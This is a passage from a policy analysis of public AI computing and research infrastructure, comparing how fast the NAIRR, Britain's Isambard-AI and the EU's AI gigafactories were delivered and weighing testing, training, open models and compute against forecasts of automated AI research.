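| Outside research: trained people | 1 to 2 years to fund and recruit (J) | 4 to 5 years (E) | Decades (J) |
| Open models | Up to 17 months (E) | Within months (E) | 1 to 2 years as a guide to current systems (J) |
| Basic discoveries | Months, if the main cost is salaries (J) | 8 years in one successful case (E) | 9 years so far for the transformer (E) |

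Most of the E entries are based on one or two cases, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. The two four-month entries for a first useful result are more reliable because they come from a survey of many projects.

Based on the entries for testing, a funder should judge a testing body by whether it can repeat its work, because a single report may be useful for only a few months. The staff, test software and agreements that produced the report can also be used to test the next model, which is a good reason to spend a year or two assembling them.

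### How quickly governments have delivered

Governments have set up some of this infrastructure in months and taken years over the rest.

| Programme | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Executive order, October 2023 | Opening, January 2024 | 3 months |
| Isambard-AI, full machine | Public announcement, September 2023 | First users, August 2025 | 23 months |
| NAIRR operations centre | Act of 2020 | Award, September 2026 | Nearly 6 years |
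| EU AI gigafactories | Plan revealed, February 2025 | Target for operation, mid-2028 | About 40 months |

The NAIRR pilot opened quickly because NSF and its partners offered machines, data and credits that already existed. The permanent programme has moved much more slowly. NSF invited bids for the operations centre on September 2, 2025, set a deadline of February 4, 2026 for full proposals, and announced the winner almost exactly a year after the invitation. GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reported that the centre would spend its first two years establishing an operating framework and working towards a single web portal. Those two years would end around September 2028. Researchers can use the pilot in the meantime, so the delay affects convenience and new capacity more than basic access.

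Britain built a new machine in less time than the United States took to plan its programme. *Isambard-AI* (2024), by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods of the University of Bristol, describes how the project began. At the start of July 2023, officials asked supercomputer operators whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol offered one with 3,000 chips in mid-July and had its first call with the government on August 18. The government then asked for the largest machine that the site's power supply allowed, and announced the award on September 13. By mid-October the university had signed a contract with HPE, which was able to fit 5,448 chips.

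The first 168 chips, about 3 per cent of the total, came in a prefabricated data centre that arrived in parts on March 11, 2024. Workers assembled it in 24 hours and had the computer running by March 26. Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* named the government's AI Safety Institute, now AISI, among the organisations that would use this first phase. So the government could offer its own testers a small machine well before the full computer was ready.

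Several advantages made this speed possible. Bristol had 5 megawatts of power available, and its site was a car park on a science park, where planning permission took eight weeks rather than the six months or more needed in the city centre. Its team was already installing another supercomputer there, also in a prefabricated data centre. McIntosh-Smith had founded the university's research group in 2010, according to the University of Bristol's *Building Isambard-AI*, so the government was hiring a team that had worked together for 13 years. The announcement also came shortly before the prime minister's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which probably helped officials decide quickly. In the United States, Lambert thought the NAIRR's biggest flaw was that it largely left out the Department of Energy, the agency with the most experience of running large computers.

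Even so, Isambard-AI was later than planned. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full machine to be in production by the end of 2024, but the University of Bristol dates its first real users to August 2025 in *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Bristol also says there that a traditional supercomputer of this scale takes three to five years from funding to deployment. Bristol has an obvious interest in that comparison, but Salmon reported that London Economics also called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" in its evaluation of the AIRR.

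Britain will find it hard to repeat this for the 20-fold expansion. A machine 20 times as powerful as Isambard-AI would need about 93 megawatts for its computing hardware if it were as efficient as Colossus 2. No university is likely to have that much spare power. Smaller upgrades at existing sites are easier. In January 2026 the government said it would increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by the spring (DSIT, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in October, probably some months late but only nine months after the announcement.

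Projects that need money from many governments and companies at once can be slow to start, as the European Union's planned AI gigafactories show. Each would be a data centre costing at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and received 77 informal proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. It did not open the formal competition for up to seven sites until July 30, 2026.

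Bids were due on November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 because it had received none, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids did not prove that companies had lost interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European supercomputing body that runs the competition, then extended the deadline again, to February 4, 2027, for bidders on one of the two funding routes, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. Bidders on the other route have until December 30 to prepare their proposals, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

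The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and see construction begin that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for operation, which looks optimistic. According to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025), it took a year to turn an empty car park into an installed 5-megawatt machine, even with funding and a supplier already in place. European researchers will get some new capacity sooner. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for Alice Recoque, a large public machine.

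### Lambert's warning about a late NAIRR

Lambert warned in his November 2024 essay that a NAIRR built in five years instead of immediately "may just not be useful for the outcomes that motivate it". He wrote that university laboratories could not grow as fast as the big companies, so the science of AI was separating from the systems that were changing the world.

He also thought that language models had left governments unusually little time. A new technology normally gains customers over many years, and people are used to it by the time it becomes crucial. The technology behind ChatGPT was well developed before anyone turned it into a popular product, so it arrived suddenly and governments tried to get involved from the start. A public programme that arrives late would miss the years in which legislators write the first rules and researchers choose what to study.

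Two years later, the pilot has kept the least expensive part of the NAIRR on schedule. If Congress paid for the machines in the Task Force's plan in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, and NSF took 23 months to open them, as long as Isambard-AI took, they would open in September 2029, almost five years after Lambert's warning. If they took the three to five years that Bristol calls typical, they would open between late 2030 and late 2032.

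Lambert's warning applies most to policy and testing. A machine that opens in 2029 cannot help anyone draft a law in 2027 or test a model that companies withdrew in 2028, although it could serve later laws and models. The warning applies less to training and basic research, where a student who starts two years late still learns most of what she needs. Lambert's own estimate of the damage was also milder than his warning suggests. He estimated that lacking the NAIRR could set academic AI back by months to years, which is a serious loss, but academics could still benefit from a programme that arrived after it.

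### If AI research is automated soon

How much delay matters depends heavily on what happens to AI in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". If it meets the new goal too, the automated researcher will arrive about six months before the NAIRR centre's first two years are over, and before any gigafactory is currently scheduled to open.

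OpenAI has stated an aim rather than a forecast, and it benefits when investors and recruits believe in ambitious dates. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. That answer concerns present systems, and models can speed up research considerably without replacing researchers. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that AI had almost doubled the pace of the company's work.

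Other forecasters expect much slower change, though they were asked about a much broader achievement than OpenAI's. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction, said 2047. OpenAI and the panel could both be right, because AI could automate AI research in 2028 and still take many years to match the best lawyers and doctors. The panel answered in April and May, before the advances of the summer and autumn, and some members might give earlier dates now.

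If a programme is useful only until AI research is automated, the date of automation determines how much a slow start matters. If automation happens in March 2028, about 16 months away, a programme that takes three months to set up will have 13 useful months, and one that takes 23 months will have none. If it happens 20 years from now, the first will have 19.75 useful years and the second about 18. Someone who expects rapid automation should therefore care mostly about speed, while someone who expects slow progress can accept the extra 20 months in return for a better programme, because the delay loses only about 8 per cent of the useful time.

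If AI research is automated early, the value of independent testing increases most. A company whose models help build its next models could change its systems faster than outsiders can examine them, so outsiders would need regular access to its internal tests and records. Knowledge for policy also becomes more valuable, because officials would have less time to decide what to require. Both are useful before and after automation, and a government can expand them without waiting for a new supercomputer.

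Training people for research careers probably loses value. During most of a doctorate started in 2027, AI would be able to do much of the work the student was learning. She might still become a good tester or adviser, since someone has to judge whether the automated research is sound and worth doing. A university that expected this future would teach her to check experiments more than to run them by hand. Long programmes of basic research also look less attractive if AI could soon do ten years of such work in one year.

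Public computing power might become more valuable, which complicates Lambert's warning. Academics lack colleagues and engineers as well as chips. If a model could do the work of those missing people, a facility with enough chips could partly make up for the shortage. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about three to ten months, depending on the test. If OpenAI reaches its goal of an automated researcher in March 2028 and that lag does not grow, public machines could be running a comparable open-weight model by January 2029.

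This depends on companies continuing to release strong open models, and Lambert doubts they will. Without open weights, academics would have to rent automated researchers from the companies they wanted to study. Open models therefore matter more if automation comes early, but there is then less time to build a public programme that can produce them.

Trained people and basic research become more valuable if automation takes decades. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2032 would have 15 years to work before the superforecasters' median date. A discovery that took a decade would still arrive in time for others to build on it. Independent testing would also matter if progress were slow, because a new model can be dangerous even if humans designed all of it.

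A funder who cannot tell whether the faster or the slower forecasts are right has good reason to start with testing, which is useful either way. A large test of one model can cost as little as $90,000. Doctoral training is a riskier investment, but abandoning it would also be risky, because no government could quickly replace five missing years of graduates if the slower forecasts proved right.

### Annual budgets and ageing chips

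Congress votes on most federal research money one year at a time. A doctorate spans four or five of those votes, and a university must decide whether to hire an engineer before it knows whether Congress will accept the proposed cuts to NSF. Lambert argued for keeping the NAIRR partly because continuity is valuable. A programme that closes for a year can lose staff permanently.

Longer budgets also have end dates. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion to the gigafactories from its current seven-year budget, which ends in 2027. The EU plans to spend another €4 billion on expanding them, but only if governments agree on the next budget.

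Chips become obsolete faster than any of these institutions change their plans. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected Isambard-AI to run for five to six years and cost over £300 million over that time, including more than £200 million for the hardware and its data centre. Spread over five and a half years, £200 million is about £36 million a year. If the chips become obsolete on a fixed date, each year of delay in opening the machine wastes that much. If the operator runs them longer to make up for the delay, researchers get the same number of hours on older equipment.

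Public machines also fall quickly in world supercomputer rankings. Salmon reported that in a year Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. This matters little to a student with a small model, but a team that needs one of the world's largest machines has to plan for a replacement almost as soon as the first one opens. Demand may also grow faster than Britain's planned 20-fold expansion. Technopolis forecast that the country would need 1.1 trillion GPU-hours in 2031, about 28 to 33 times its estimate of current demand, though its estimates are hard to reconcile with the size of existing machines.

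The NAIRR Task Force's plan to buy equipment every two years would keep it from all ageing at once. But each purchase would be a smaller machine, and a team training a large model may need all the chips in one place.

### Matching the money to the task

Chips for urgent tests need to be reserved before anyone knows which model will need testing. AISI's guaranteed share of the AIRR already does this for one government body. A facility could do the same for independent testers by reserving 100 chips, less than 2 per cent of Isambard-AI. At $2 per GPU-hour, a year's use of them would be worth about $1.75 million. Other researchers could use the chips between urgent tests if their programs regularly saved their progress and stopped when an urgent test arrived. Testers of closed models would need access agreements signed in advance and a similar reserve of cash to pay for the developers' services.

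Renting suits needs that are hard to predict. The British government has set aside up to £250 million for extra cloud capacity for the AIRR. At $1.30 to the pound and $2 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 162 million GPU-hours, as much as Isambard-AI could supply in 3.4 years. The government could use this capacity without waiting for construction and switch to newer chips as they appeared. But it would have no hardware left to use when the money ran out. A university that owns its machine can keep it running through a bad budget year if someone pays for electricity and staff.

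The gigafactories combine renting with a long commitment. The EU and participating states promise to buy computing time once a facility opens, and private partners raise the money to build it. The EU's share can be at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and states must at least match it. Public buyers pay nothing for a facility that never opens, which protects taxpayers from the worst delays. But bidders have to find other customers for the remaining capacity, and Open Future points out that these may include the large foreign cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less. The arrangement also relies on Europeans wanting computing of this kind and scale in 2028, and it doesn't help a tester who needs a few hundred chips next month.

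Training and open research need long grants more than fast ones. NSF's award for the NAIRR operations centre runs for five years, as does a $24.5 million award for shared data services led from Madison, Wisconsin. The Madison-led award supports more than 15 full-time employees on the Madison campus, according to the Center for High Throughput Computing's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone*. Engineers are more likely to accept a job with several years of funding than one tied to a three-month computing award.

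Even a five-year grant lasts only about as long as one doctorate. If a professor takes on a student in the third year, the student's funding will probably run out before graduation unless the grant is renewed. A funder could solve this by paying for every student through to graduation, even if it ended the rest of the project. It could then stop buying chips for work that had become outdated without cutting off students partway through their training.
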